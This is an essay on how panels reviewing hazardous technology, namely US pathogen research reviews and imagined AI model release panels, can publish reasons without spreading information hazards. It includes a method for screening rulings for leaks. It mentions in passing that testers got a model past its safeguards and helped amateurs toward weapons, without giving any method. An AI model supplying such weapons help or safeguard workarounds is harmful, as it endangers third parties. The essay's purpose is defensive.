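# Publishing reasoned rulings on hazardous technology without disclosing the hazards

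## Why panels give reasons, and how reasons can do harm

Governments and companies ask panels of experts whether work on some dangerous technologies may go ahead. The US health department began doing this in 2017, when it introduced P3CO reviews for funding of research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. AI developers face a similar choice each time they consider releasing a powerful model. The public expects an explanation of such decisions, but publishing one can create some of the same danger the experts were asked to assess.

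A release panel is a group of experts that decides or advises whether an AI model may be released. In an imaginary case, a developer applies to publish a new model, and the panel's testers find that it can help a person with little training past a difficulty that usually stops amateurs from making a certain weapon. The panel refuses, and the developer, journalists and legislators ask why. A full answer would include the weapon, the difficulty, the testers' questions and the model's answers, so it would reveal much of the information the refusal was meant to withhold. Saying only that the model is too dangerous would reveal none of these details, but nobody outside the panel could tell whether it was true.

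### What counts as a reasoned ruling

A reasoned ruling is a published decision that states the outcome, the standard the panel applied, its findings, and why those findings led to that outcome. US law has long required roughly this of agency decisions made on a formal record. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, these decisions must include "findings and conclusions, and the reasons or basis" for them on every material issue, along with the order itself.

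A bare announcement gives only the outcome. Courts issue these constantly, and often sensibly. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer notes in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* that the US Supreme Court received 8,922 petitions in its 2006 term and decided 73 cases with full opinions; it could hardly have explained every refusal to hear a case. Silence on weightier matters draws complaints. In *Empty Reasons?*, the law professor Edward Stiglitz (2021) describes the controversy over a federal appeals court that upholds some agency decisions with a one-word opinion. Naming a reason without explaining it helps little. In *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, Richard Fallon imagines a judge who writes that the plaintiff wins because a famous precedent "so dictates", without saying how the precedent applies to the case. A panel that wrote only "refused on biosecurity grounds" would likewise fail to explain how those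 grounds applied.

A transcript has the opposite fault, because it records everything the members said on the way to the decision. Political scientists call publishing deliberations "transparency in process", and publishing a decision with its facts and reasons, as a reasoned ruling does, "transparency in rationale". De Fine Licht and Naurin (2010), in *Open Procedures and public legitimacy*, take the distinction from the political theorist Jane Mansbridge. Schauer adds that even a judge's opinion seldom reports how the judge reached the result. Often the judge sees the outcome first, almost by intuition, and then writes down the legal support for it. This is usually a complaint about judges, but it also means that a panel can justify its decision honestly without saying which test first alarmed it or who thought of that test, so long as the published reasons are enough to support the result.

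A press statement explains a decision for news coverage and is often written by people who took no part in the decision. It may be accurate, but it need not address the standard the panel applied or its findings, and it does not bind the panel in later cases.

### What the reasons are for

Members of an expert panel do not stand for election, and few will lose pay over a poor judgment. Stiglitz makes this point about judges and civil servants, and argues that the duty to explain replaces the missing incentives. He tested this using a change in US contracting rules. From March 2011, officials had to publicly justify awarding a contract worth more than $20 million without competition under a programme for disadvantaged small businesses. They could still award smaller ones without giving reasons. Stiglitz compared the large contracts with the small ones, before and after the change. In his 2021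 working paper, he estimated that the requirement cut the probability of an award without competition by 35 to 50 percentage points. The higher estimates came from contracts just above and below $20 million. They deserve little weight, because his published version (2025) reports that sophisticated entities were sorting themselves around that threshold. The main comparison still showed a substantial effect.

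That result counts against the legal realists' view, held for about a century, that officials decide first and find reasons afterwards. It does not refute that view for every setting, because it is harder to observe whether a panel judged a weapons risk well than whether an official held a competition. The requirement also had drawbacks. Agencies made fewer large awards under the programme, and firms near Washington gained ground while firms with tribal connections lost it. Stiglitz suspects that the duty to give reasons favours those with lawyers close at hand, and a panel that hears both large and small laboratories might bear that in mind. In an earlier laboratory game of Stiglitz's, people who had to explain themselves gave more money to their partners, and the effect seemed strongest when they expected someone to review the explanation. This matters for secrecy because the reviewer need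 not be the general public.

Reasons also let other people find mistakes. In *Labor Board v. Metropolitan Life Ins. Co.* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the National Labor Relations Board's approval of a group of insurance employees as a unit for collective bargaining. The statute allowed the Board to consider how far the union had already organised the workers, but not to let that factor control the result. The Board had not said what it relied on, so the Court could not tell whether the decision was lawful. The Board's lawyers offered reasons on appeal, but the Court did not accept them because the reasons had to be the Board's own. Similarly, when a release panel refuses without explanation, its critics cannot tell whether the refusal rests on a sound test, a botched test or a competitor's lobbying.

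The next applicant needs the reasons too. Schauer, who discusses this in his 1995 article "Giving Reasons" and in the later book, observes that a reason is nearly always broader than the decision it supports. Someone who says she is carrying an umbrella because the forecast is for rain implies that she will carry one on other days with the same forecast. A court that gives a reason likewise announces something close to a rule. Others rely on it, so Schauer compares giving reasons to making a promise. The commitment is presumptive, since the court can later depart from it by showing a real difference between cases. Courts sometimes break the commitment without doing so, and lawyers call a decision unprincipled when the court won't apply its reason to later cases. In 1948 the Supreme Court struck down racial restrictions in private property deeds, reasoning that a court's enforcement turned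 private discrimination into action by the state. It then declined to apply that reason to every will, contract and trespass claim that came before judges.

If a release panel refuses one model because it gives untrained people working help with a mass-casualty weapon, it has presumptively bound itself to refuse the next model that does so, whoever built it. This helps developers plan, but it leaves the panel less freedom in a field that changes quickly, and Schauer accepts that deciders may reasonably prefer narrow reasons to keep that freedom. The obvious way to keep a reason narrow is to tie it to the particular facts, but here those facts are often dangerous to publish, a problem ordinary courts seldom face. A general reason is safer to publish but binds the panel in more cases.

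The evidence that reasons help losers accept a decision is weaker. In *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, De Fine Licht and colleagues (2011) gave people short descriptions of decisions in a school and varied how much they learned about them. Careful reasons given after a closed-door decision could raise acceptance significantly, and opening the whole discussion did better only when it came close to an ideal of respectful, rational argument. This is encouraging for a panel that must deliberate in private. But in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, an experiment with 1,546 Dutch adults, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (2019) found that information about an enforcement decision raised trust in the education and health inspectorates but not in the financial regulator. Reasons had a more pronounced effect than other kinds of information only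 for education. In the survey experiments of *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, respondents who got the outcome they wanted found the decision much more acceptable than those who did not. A panel should therefore not expect a well-reasoned ruling to reconcile a developer to a refusal, though it may do more for onlookers with no stake in the result.

### How a true sentence does damage

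Publishing reasons can create what the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, named an information hazard. This is a risk that arises from spreading true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom sets aside false information, though it can also do harm, and a panel worried about its own accurate findings can do the same.

Three of Bostrom's many types of information hazard matter for a ruling. A data hazard comes from specific detail, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or the blueprint of a weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable reader could develop without the detail; sometimes learning that something can be done is enough. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a dangerous possibility, even one already in the open literature. A malicious person has to search among many ways to do harm, and a list of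 the ones that worried the experts shortens that search.

The imaginary refusal could create all three kinds of hazard. The testers' questions and the model's answers are data, the finding that the model gets an amateur past the difficulty is an idea, and the name of the weapon directs attention. A sentence can therefore be hazardous even if its contents are already public. Deleting it can also be risky. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden information is valuable.

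Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to a hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist, so none of this is a general case for silence. He does not try to estimate how common or serious the hazards are. He also cites the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that access to secrets is many insiders' chief source of power. Outsiders therefore have some reason to be suspicious when such insiders say that a document must stay secret.

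Much of the difficulty comes from dual use, which means that the same knowledge or tool can serve both good and harmful ends. Bostrom's example is biology, which provides ways to fight disease and may also provide weapons. A panel cannot sort dual-use findings into safe and dangerous ones, because many are both. The same paragraph may show a hospital planner what to prepare for and an attacker what to target. Bostrom notes that the more effectively defenders focus on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an enemy.

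A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters it acquires in training, lets anyone run and alter the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for misuse, add safeguards or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, it can do none of this for the copies that others hold, and publication cannot be undone. So a panel will usually ask about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. It may also set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers restrictions. The wording of a ruling also matters more for these models, because if it describes a dangerous ability, no one can patch every copy.

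### Four grounds for secrecy

Besides the hazard, panels cite commercial confidentiality, the safety of their reviewers and the need for candid discussion as reasons to withhold part of a ruling. All of these can be legitimate, but they protect different people and justify withholding different things.

When the reason for secrecy is the hazard itself, the panel should withhold only the sentences that would help someone misuse the technology, and only for as long as they would help. The developer's consent to publication doesn't change this, because the people at risk are third parties.

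Commercial confidentiality belongs to the company, which can waive it. The remedy for protecting it can be narrow. Under New York's administrative law, as published by the New York State Senate, an agency may, on request, delete references to trade secrets from its published decisions if disclosure would substantially injure someone's competitive position. The agency must still give findings and reasons when it rules against a party in an adjudication.

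Reviewers who assess weapons risks may be threatened or approached by people who want what they know. A panel can protect them by withholding names and identifying details, and Bostrom lists reviewer anonymity among the commonly accepted exceptions to openness. The panel can still publish its members' fields of expertise and how it handled conflicts of interest, and the need to protect its members doesn't justify withholding its argument.

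The need for candour is a reason to keep a panel's discussions private. De Fine Licht and Naurin collect reasons to think that people deliberate worse in public, because they may conform, posture for the audience, or move the real conversation elsewhere. After cameras entered meetings of the EU's Council of Ministers, the commissioner Margot Wallström joked that the participants were gaining weight because the private lunches beforehand had grown so long. In Sweden, where most official papers eventually become public, officials took to settling things orally, and one critic remarked that citizens had won the right to examine empty cabinets. The remedy is to close the meeting and publish the reasons, since the need for candour can justify withholding a transcript but is a poor reason to withhold the ruling.

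A panel that labels all four grounds for withholding "security" invites the suspicion Kantrowitz described. It will probably also withhold too much, because the most serious ground makes the others seem more serious than they are.

Even justified secrecy undermines some purposes of giving reasons more than others. Having to explain itself to one well-informed reader may still discipline a panel, and that reader may catch its mistakes. But the next applicant cannot follow an unpublished standard, and the public can hardly accept reasons it has never seen. Panels can limit this loss in several ways. Redaction removes passages from a document that the panel otherwise publishes. A closed annex holds the classified or otherwise restricted parts of a ruling, which only authorised readers may see. A gist is a public summary of a withheld passage that leaves out the sensitive detail. A reviewer independent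 of the ruling's author can also read the withheld material and report publicly on it.

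## Deciding what the ruling must say: lessons from the US pathogen reviews

In a Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) review, a group of federal officials advised on whether an experiment on a dangerous germ was safe enough to fund. The reviews covered "enhanced" pathogens, meaning germs that researchers have made more transmissible or more virulent and that could then spread widely and make many people seriously ill. The group considered only four projects before a new policy replaced the scheme in 2026, few enough to go through nearly everything the public learned about each decision and see what was missing.

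*Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described how a review worked. A scientist applied for funding to an agency of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), in practice always the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where peer reviewers judged the science. If NIH was considering funding the project and "reasonably anticipated" that the work would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, it had to refer the proposal to the review group. The group assessed the risks, the benefits and the laboratory's ability to work safely. Its advice did not bind NIH, which made the final decision.

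### Open rules and private decisions

The White House science office issued the guidance behind the scheme in January 2017, and HHS adopted its own framework that December. Thomas Inglesby, who directed a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, and the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch were two of the scheme's best-known critics. Their criticism of the department in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (2020) quotes the guidance's instruction that agencies should "to the maximum extent possible" be transparent with the public about "funded projects" involving these pathogens. The instruction covered only funded projects, so it left out any that the reviewers might refuse.

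The first two cases, both on avian influenza, reached the group in 2018. They came from the laboratories in Wisconsin and the Netherlands whose bird flu work had started the controversy in 2011. NIH had first funded both projects in 2013, and the government's pause on such experiments had interrupted them in October 2014. The group found both acceptable with changes, but nobody told the public. The journal *Science* broke the news in early 2019, according to *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*, a press clipping kept by the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

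Lipsitch and Inglesby responded in the *Washington Post*. KFF's *U.S. Government Must Be Transparent* gives their headline as "The U.S. is funding dangerous experiments it doesn't want you to know about". HHS and NIH soon publicised the two projects but did not release the risk reviews.

NIH (2019) defended that choice on 5 March in a statement from its director, Francis Collins. Collins pointed out that every step of the three years of policymaking after the pause had been open to the public, and that anyone could look up a funded project in NIH's online database. He wrote that the reviews of particular proposals were not public "to preserve confidentiality and to allow for candid critique". The public could therefore read the tests that a project had to pass and find out that two projects had passed them, but could not learn why.

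### What the critics wanted published

Inglesby and Lipsitch asked HHS to publish who took part in each review and the basis of the decision, including the government's assessment of benefits and risks. For future projects, they wanted this assessment, with any dissenting views, published before the researchers received any money. They also wanted most reviewers to come from outside the funding agency and its parent department. Because it was unclear what level of government had approved the first two projects, they wanted the head of NIH or the health secretary to sign each approval.

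Inglesby and Lipsitch accepted that publishing reviews of enhanced pathogen research went well beyond normal practice. NIH does not publish its reviews of ordinary grant applications, and they thought that was right. When a panel picks the wrong ordinary project, the public loses whatever a better project would have produced, but if it wrongly approves work on an enhanced pathogen, people who had no part in the research may die. They argued that the researchers' interest in confidentiality should therefore give way to public safety. HHS could still leave out details that would harm a scientist's competitive position, provided that the reasons for the decision stayed clear.

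In the same article, Inglesby and Lipsitch asked for less openness about the research itself. NIH normally requires its scientists to publish their results, and journals often require authors to share materials with other laboratories. For enhanced pathogens, Inglesby and Lipsitch wanted a presumption against sharing materials, because HHS can check the safety of the laboratory it funds but not of every laboratory that later repeats the work. They also complained that the 2017 framework mentioned "responsible communication" of results without defining it. They thought moving the work into classified programmes would not solve the problem, since other countries might then wonder what the United States was doing in secret.

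Asking for the reasons is compatible with opposing release of the materials. A panel can explain why it thinks a laboratory is competent, or why the same knowledge can't be had more safely, without helping anyone to repeat the experiment. But Inglesby and Lipsitch did not work out how to write the assessment. The only omissions from it that they discuss are those that protect a researcher's competitive position. A detailed risk assessment, published before the work begins, could describe a dangerous experiment that nobody has yet done and explain what experts expect it to achieve. Their proposal needs another exception, for details that would help someone misuse the work.

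### The argument over names

For the next few years, politicians argued mostly about who the reviewers were. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases, told members of Congress in July 2021 that he would share the names. Collins told reporters he was willing to do so too. Neither had done so by 21 September, when two senior House Republicans, Comer and Jordan, wrote to the health secretary. Their *Letter to HHS Re. P3 Membership* (2021) gave the department two weeks to supply the members' names, titles and agencies.

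HHS did give some names to Republican staff of another House committee, but in confidence, citing the reviewers' personal security. This comes from an April 2022 letter that the House Energy and Commerce Committee's Republicans summarised in *E&C Republicans Want Answers on Secretive Nature of HHS Research's Review Process*. Chris Hassell, the HHS official who chaired the review group, had briefed the staff twice in 2021. He would not name members but said which agencies they came from, and explained that NIH's members worked in the director's office, not in the institutes that might pay for the research. According to the letter, Hassell also accepted "the need for more transparency", in a passage that The Federalist quoted in *secretive committee on risky virus research should be more open chair says* (2022).

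Some of the committee's other questions were more useful than the request for names. It asked whether a member of the review group could judge a proposal from a past co-author, and whether the group included anyone with expertise in ethics, as the framework required. HHS could have answered both questions publicly without identifying anyone.

Five months later three Republican senators complained that the health secretary had still not replied. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Rick Scott (2022), noted that HHS had last updated its web page on the reviews a year earlier. The senators reasonably asked for a full list of approvals and denials, but they also asked for every document, meeting note and calendar date. Meeting notes would expose the frank discussion that Collins wanted to protect, and a finished ruling would make most of them unnecessary. But HHS had published almost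 no reasons, so the senators had little else to ask for.

### The advisers and the auditors

In early 2023 two official bodies examined the secrecy of the reviews and reached overlapping conclusions. One, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (2023), found the extra review "generally appropriate" and thought the group seemed to have suitable expertise. It noted that the process protected personal and proprietary information and made open discussion easier, but concluded that the public would need more transparency to trust the reviews.

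GAO was less comfortable. Its auditors assessed the scheme against five elements of effective oversight that they had earlier applied to nuclear safety and high-containment laboratories: the ability to perform reviews, transparency, technical expertise, independence and enforcement authority. The lack of information about the group's membership made it harder for them to tell whether the group had the expertise to judge the proposals. HHS published the fields that the group had to cover, such as biosafety, law and ethics, but not the members' qualifications. The advisory board may well have been right to think the members suitable, but an outsider who read both reports couldn't check.

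GAO also found that HHS did not explain how the group applied its criteria, though officials could do so when the auditors asked. For example, the group judged whether an institution could do the work safely by looking at its record of following biosafety and biosecurity rules. HHS had not published this information, which would help the next applicant but not a terrorist.

The auditors found another gap earlier in the process. The group could review only what a funding agency sent it, and nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some readers would take it to mean more likely than not, while others would require certainty. NIH officials considered the wording adequate, although NIH's infectious disease institute had written extra guidance advising its staff to refer doubtful cases. A panel can publish a full ruling on every case it hears and still leave the public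 unaware of the proposals that never reached it. So a decision that a case falls outside the panel's remit also needs a short published reason.

GAO recommended that HHS define the phrase and share non-sensitive information about the members' expertise and the use of the criteria. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and as of December 2025 it had not taken either step.

### Four decisions and how much HHS explained

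The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which coordinated the reviews, lists four projects in its official account, *Research Reviews*. The review group accepted the two from 2018 with changes. It found the enhanced-pathogen parts of the other two, referred in 2019 and 2024, unacceptable as proposed. NIH later funded the rest of the 2019 project but none of the 2024 one. ASPR does not publish information about the refused proposals "because the work was not funded".

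This account gives the outcomes. Comparing it with the eight criteria in the 2017 framework, which GAO reprinted, shows how far it also gives reasons. Independent experts had to judge the science sound. The pathogen had to be a credible source of a future human pandemic. The benefits had to justify the risks, and no equally effective but safer method could be available. The scientists and their institution had to be able to work safely and respond to accidents, and they had to be expected to communicate the results responsibly. The type of funding had to allow continuing oversight, and the research had to be ethically justifiable.

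For the two approvals, ASPR reports findings that match three of the eight criteria. It reports that peer reviewers found the science meritorious, that the funding allowed special conditions, and that there were "no feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods" that posed less risk. The finding about alternatives repeats the criterion almost word for word, and ASPR does not say which kinds of alternative the group considered or why they fell short. ASPR also reports that the group recommended changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks, but it does not describe the benefits, the risks or the changes. It publishes no findings about the laboratories' competence, the plan for communicating results or the ethics of the work.

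Even less is public about the refusals. A scientist planning a similar project cannot tell whether the group thought the experiment was too dangerous regardless of its benefit, thought a safer method would suffice, or doubted the laboratory. Each reason would call for a different new proposal. HHS could have named the failed criterion in one sentence without revealing anything about the pathogen.

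Even what the group decided in 2019 is unclear. According to ASPR, it found the enhanced-pathogen work "not acceptable for HHS funding as proposed". But in January 2023 GAO reported that the group had found the same project acceptable with additional safeguards, and that NIH funded it after a revision removed the enhanced-pathogen work. The two accounts agree on what NIH funded, and they may even describe the same advice, since a project that needs more safeguards is in a sense unacceptable as proposed. But if GAO's account is right, the experts would have allowed the work and NIH was more cautious than they were, whereas if ASPR's is right, the experts refused it. Anyone treating the case as a precedent needs to know which is correct, and a dated one-page ruling would have settled it.

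### Did the secrecy prevent misuse?

HHS and NIH gave different reasons for withholding different items. Hassell told GAO that keeping the members' names confidential protected their privacy and the integrity of the review, and other officials added that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in such research. HHS cited applicants' intellectual property as a reason for withholding the assessments, while NIH cited confidentiality and candour. ASPR's reason for withholding the refused proposals is that nobody funded them.

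The reasons officials gave for withholding particular items concerned reviewers, applicants and good discussion, and did not include preventing misuse. HHS did consider the problem in January 2020, when it asked the biosecurity advisory board how to balance security against transparency in sharing information about this research, but in 2022 it changed the board's task to reviewing the policies themselves.

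Withholding the names did little to prevent misuse. A list of officials contains no biological information, though someone could use it to choose whom to approach or threaten. Withholding them did protect the officials, and the threats they described are a serious reason to keep names private. But those threats don't justify hiding how many members had worked in a high-containment laboratory, or how the group dealt with conflicts of interest. NIH's practice elsewhere also makes it harder to defend keeping every name secret. NIH publishes the rosters of its ordinary review committees, as Inglesby and Lipsitch noted. In 2025 it began posting the rosters of the biosafety committees that research institutions must set up to oversee genetic work with microbes and other organisms. Members of those committees may face some of the same hostility, so NIH must think the benefit can outweigh the risk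 in at least some cases.

The risk-benefit analyses are the documents most likely to contain something dangerous. An honest analysis might describe how the experiment was expected to change a virus, or where a laboratory's security was weak. HHS would have had good grounds for removing such passages, but it withheld the entire analysis, and its stated reasons, candour and intellectual property, do not justify that well. The need for candour is a reason to keep the group's discussion private, but a much weaker one once the group has reached a conclusion. Intellectual property matters most before competitors know that a project exists, and NIH had been funding these two projects since 2013 and listed them in a public database. Their results were also likely to appear in scientific journals. If someone planning misuse could learn anything from this research, they would probably learn far more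 from the published experiment than from an official's summary of why it was worth doing.

Keeping the refused proposals secret probably prevented the most misuse, although HHS never gave that as a reason. A refused proposal may contain a workable plan for something that experts considered too dangerous to attempt, and no later paper will make it public. A list of such plans would create the attention hazard that Bostrom describes. ASPR's stated reason for secrecy would cover a harmless proposal equally well, and would stop applying if another funder paid for the dangerous one, so it protects dangerous proposals only by accident. ASPR also identifies the larger research programme behind the 2019 project, because NIH funded the rest of it. A reader therefore knows roughly where the refused experiment would have taken place, but not why the group objected.

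The officials had a stronger case for confidentiality than their critics usually allowed. Scientists applying for grants disclose their best unpublished ideas, and they would disclose less if rivals could read rejected proposals. Reviewers may write blander comments if they expect to see them in a congressional letter. Collins was describing normal peer review, which is confidential and works reasonably well. These considerations justify closed meetings, unnamed reviewers and unpublished proposals, but they don't explain why HHS couldn't write two or three pages of its own on each decision.

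### What the government already shares with itself

GAO returned to the subject in *High Risk Research* (completed in January 2026 and released in February), a wider audit of how HHS reviews pathogen research. It called the information on ASPR's page a positive step that helped the public understand how HHS reviews and reduces risks. But it found that HHS agencies had already compiled much of the information the public lacked and were sending it to other parts of the government. In December 2024, for instance, they reported to the president's homeland security adviser on research that others could misuse, including the risks that reviewers had found and the measures in place to reduce them.

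The auditors asked why the public could not have a version of this. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration replied that no rule required them to publish it. ASPR and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) favoured releasing general information, including how many proposals the agencies had reviewed and how many they had rejected because of risk. CDC officials asked for care over "potential security risks", but GAO's examples are proprietary and private information.

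Some comparable figures were already public. The programme that regulates the most dangerous pathogens and toxins publishes how many restricted experiments it approves and denies each year. Since June 2025, institutions that do genetic research with NIH money have also had to post their biosafety committees' minutes, and NIH regards these minutes as a record of the reasons for each decision. A university committee may therefore have to explain itself in more detail than the federal group did for far riskier work. Minutes are a clumsy way to publish reasons, because they mix the reasons with the discussion and someone has to check every page for sensitive detail.

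GAO recommended that HHS regularly publish the outcomes of its risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk and the number of higher-risk projects it supports. HHS again neither agreed nor disagreed. It pointed out that the most dangerous research was suspended under a May 2025 executive order, and promised transparency once a new policy was in place.

### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This covers work that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. Projects that might fall into this category go to a single independent review body for the whole government, which agencies had 90 days, until 18 October, to set up. The body should normally advise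 on a proposal within 90 days of receiving the papers, or within 30 days for urgent national security cases.

The body must report publicly once a year on its recommendations. It must avoid releasing information that might compromise national security, the safety and security of research, confidential business information, sensitive information about identifiable people, or legitimate intellectual property. This duty is better than the 2017 promise because it covers recommendations, including refusals, whereas the old guidance covered funded projects. The exceptions are also more sensible than the reasons HHS used to give for withholding information. They now clearly cover misuse, under national security and the safety and security of research, and no longer include the need for candour.

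The wording gives the body wide discretion over what to withhold, however. It must avoid anything that "might" compromise one of these interests, which could cover almost any detail. It does not have to state which exception it used, or even that it left something out. It must "provide the names" of its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but the policy does not specify whether the names will be public. The body will write its own criteria for reviewing proposals, with no express duty to publish them. Funding agencies must send separate annual reports to White House officials, suggesting better ways to assess risk, but the policy does not provide for publishing these reports. GAO had criticised much the same arrangement six months earlier.

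The body had not published any reviews on ASPR's page by early December 2026. The section for 2026 was a placeholder. ASPR said there that a federally funded research centre would administer the body, to keep it independent, and that details would follow. The lack of published reviews is not yet evidence of secrecy. The body may have had nothing to decide, because the suspension of this research continues until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists. A body created in the autumn of 2026 also need not produce an annual report until the following year.

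### A yearly report or a ruling for each case

An annual report does some things better than a series of rulings. Unlike a single ruling, it can show how many proposals the body received, how many it refused and how long its reviews took, and readers can compare one year with the next. It can also group refusals, for example by stating that the body refused three proposals because a safer method was available. This makes it harder to connect a reason with a particular experiment. The wait before publication also gives the body time to consider whether a detail is still dangerous.

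Grouping cases works only if there are enough of them. The P3CO group decided four in about seven years, and an annual report on a single refusal would amount to a brief, delayed ruling on that case. The new body may well get more cases, because its remit is wider and agencies must screen every life sciences proposal they consider funding.

Most purposes of giving reasons depend on a particular decision, and a yearly summary serves them poorly. A refused applicant wants to know what to change in the next proposal. Someone living near the laboratory wants to know before the work starts, while an objection could still affect it. A critic who thinks the body misjudged the alternatives needs to see what it concluded about them in that case. Under the July policy, the body could approve a project in January, and the public might not hear of it until the end of the year, perhaps only as part of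 a total. Inglesby and Lipsitch wanted the assessment published before any funding because they considered the risk of this research unprecedented. Timing matters for a release panel too, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, and a panel that reported only once a year would give its reasons too late for anyone to act on them.

A panel can both publish a short ruling with each decision and use an annual report for totals, cases it declined to hear, and details that are safe to release only after a delay.

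### The minimum content of a ruling

Both the advisory board and GAO argued that more openness would build trust. The experiments in the previous section support this only in part, since giving reasons helped in some settings but not others, and none of the participants were judging a pandemic risk. Someone who believes no one should ever enhance a pathogen will probably reject an approval however well HHS explains it.

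The P3CO case is a stronger argument for publishing reasons, because it shows what went wrong without them. Auditors could not assess the group's expertise, official accounts of one decision differed, and applicants could not learn from a refusal. The table below lists the information that would have prevented these failures, along with the dissent that Inglesby and Lipsitch asked for. The right-hand column shows how much of this the public received about the four projects.

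| A ruling should state | What the public received from P3CO |
|---|---|
| **Outcome:** what the panel permits or refuses, and the date | Yes, for all four, but for the first two only after the press revealed them. Accounts of the 2019 advice differ. |
| **Standard:** the test the panel applied, and how it understood any vague terms | Partly. HHS published eight criteria but did not define "reasonably anticipated" or explain how the group applied the criteria. |
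| **Who decided:** names where safe, otherwise expertise, employers and handling of conflicts | Partly. The public knew the chair and the required fields, but not the members or their qualifications. |
| **Types of evidence:** what kinds of tests, documents and advice the panel used | Partly. ASPR mentions peer review, risk-benefit analyses and risk reduction plans, but not what they covered. |
| **Benefits weighed:** what good the work might do, and for whom | No. ASPR mentions only that changes would increase the benefits. |
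| **Alternatives:** safer ways to get the same benefit, and why they would or would not do | Partly. There is one sentence for the two approvals and nothing for the refusals. |
| **Conditions:** what the applicant must do, and who checks | Partly. ASPR reports that changes became terms of the awards. GAO later gave extra reporting as an example. |
| **Dissent:** whether anyone disagreed, and on what point | No. |
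| **What is withheld and why:** each omission, with its own ground | Partly. Officials gave general reasons but never listed what they had left out. |

Of the nine items, arguably only the outcome was published in full under P3CO. Most of the gaps could have been filled without technical detail. On dissent, a panel could write that two of its eleven members would have refused the project because they doubted the laboratory's safety record. On evidence about an AI model, a panel could write that it relied on a trial with untrained volunteers, tests by specialists and a search of what was already public.

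The list of omissions needs careful wording. "We have removed a paragraph on the developer's security, because it would help a thief" is usually harmless. But "We have removed the name of the one pathogen that the model could help to make" reveals that such a pathogen exists, and that there is only one. The entries on evidence, benefits and conditions can also help someone do harm if they are too specific. If the panel makes a laboratory repair a particular lock as a condition, a burglar learns where to try first. The panel can avoid this by requiring an independent security inspection before work begins. A panel can include all nine entries in every ruling, but it still has to check what someone who wanted to do harm could learn from each sentence.

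## Finding the sentences that would help a misuser

Most sentences in a draft ruling are harmless, and a panel that treats them all as suspect will publish very little. It needs a way to find the few that matter. A panel could screen a draft like this:

1. Decide who might misuse the technology and what they already know. An amateur and a government laboratory would learn different things from the same sentence.
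2. Go through the draft sentence by sentence, noting anything that such a person would want to know.
3. Search for the same information in public sources, and estimate how much work the person would save by reading it in the ruling.
4. Ask what the public would lose if the sentence were vaguer. Reword it to keep the reason and drop the help, or mark it for withholding if no wording does both.
5. Read the whole ruling again alongside the panel's earlier rulings and anything the applicant has published.
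6. Give the result to a capable person who has not seen the withheld material, and ask them to guess what it is.

The guessing matters because the drafters already know the answer, so they are poor judges of how easy it is to guess.

### Six ways a text can leak

Instructions are the easiest leak to spot. If the draft of the imaginary refusal quoted the model's answers, a reader could follow them. An account of how the testers got past the model's safeguards also gives instructions, which may work on other models. The panel can replace both with the result: "Untrained volunteers completed tasks with the model that they could not complete with a search engine." That still supports a refusal without telling readers how to do anything harmful.

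A sentence can also point to a promising direction without explaining how to proceed. "The model helped most with the second stage of production" contains no method, but someone stuck at that stage learns that the model is worth asking. References can have the same effect, and so can emphasis, for example if the draft spends a page on one weapon and a line on each of the others. The US Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) allows employees who come across nuclear secrets in public sources to collect published articles on a general subject, but not to limit the collection to articles that contain secrets. A panel's bibliography needs the same care. It is safer to use the terms of the published standard, such as "help with a weapon capable of mass casualties", and to cite the general literature or nothing.

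A sentence that confirms something works is harder to notice, because it may add no new fact. Many dangerous ideas already circulate alongside wrong ones, and a misuser doesn't know which deserve months of work. *H-bomb headaches* (Wellerstein, 2015) gives an example from 1950, when Scientific American ran articles on the hydrogen bomb by two physicists. Louis Ridenour had no connection with weapons work and could write what he liked. Hans Bethe was closely involved in it, and officials had passages deleted from his article, although Ridenour's had contained the same basic information a month earlier. A remark by Ridenour about what the bomb required revealed little, but an adversary could infer from the same remark by Bethe that government scientists had found no easier way. A release panel also has inside knowledge, so it can't assume that a statement is safe to repeat just because someone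 else has published it.

Refusing to comment can confirm things too. Wellerstein recalls that the Atomic Energy Commission would sometimes have "no comment" on one paragraph but not on another. The Department of Energy now warns its staff against this and suggests a stock reply to every question on a secret subject: "We do not comment on this type of information." A panel could use one fixed sentence about its test methods in every ruling, including those on harmless models. It cannot avoid confirmation entirely, because everyone will learn from a refusal on weapons grounds that some model can help with weapons. Even knowing that may help others get started. The quantum computing researcher Craig Gidney has described how a withheld result was rediscovered.

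Figures can reveal how far a model passed a threshold. Suppose the capability threshold is a doubling of amateurs' success rate, and the draft reports that the model raised the rate ninefold. To justify a refusal, the panel needs to say only that the model passed the threshold. A thief could use the ninefold figure to judge how much the weights are worth stealing, and a misuser could use similar figures in later rulings to rank the models. Approvals have the same problem, since "just below the threshold" suggests that a little more training would be enough to pass it. "Below the threshold, by a margin the panel considers adequate" is safer, though critics then can't tell how close the decision was. The panel must also remove any other numbers from which a reader could calculate the figure.

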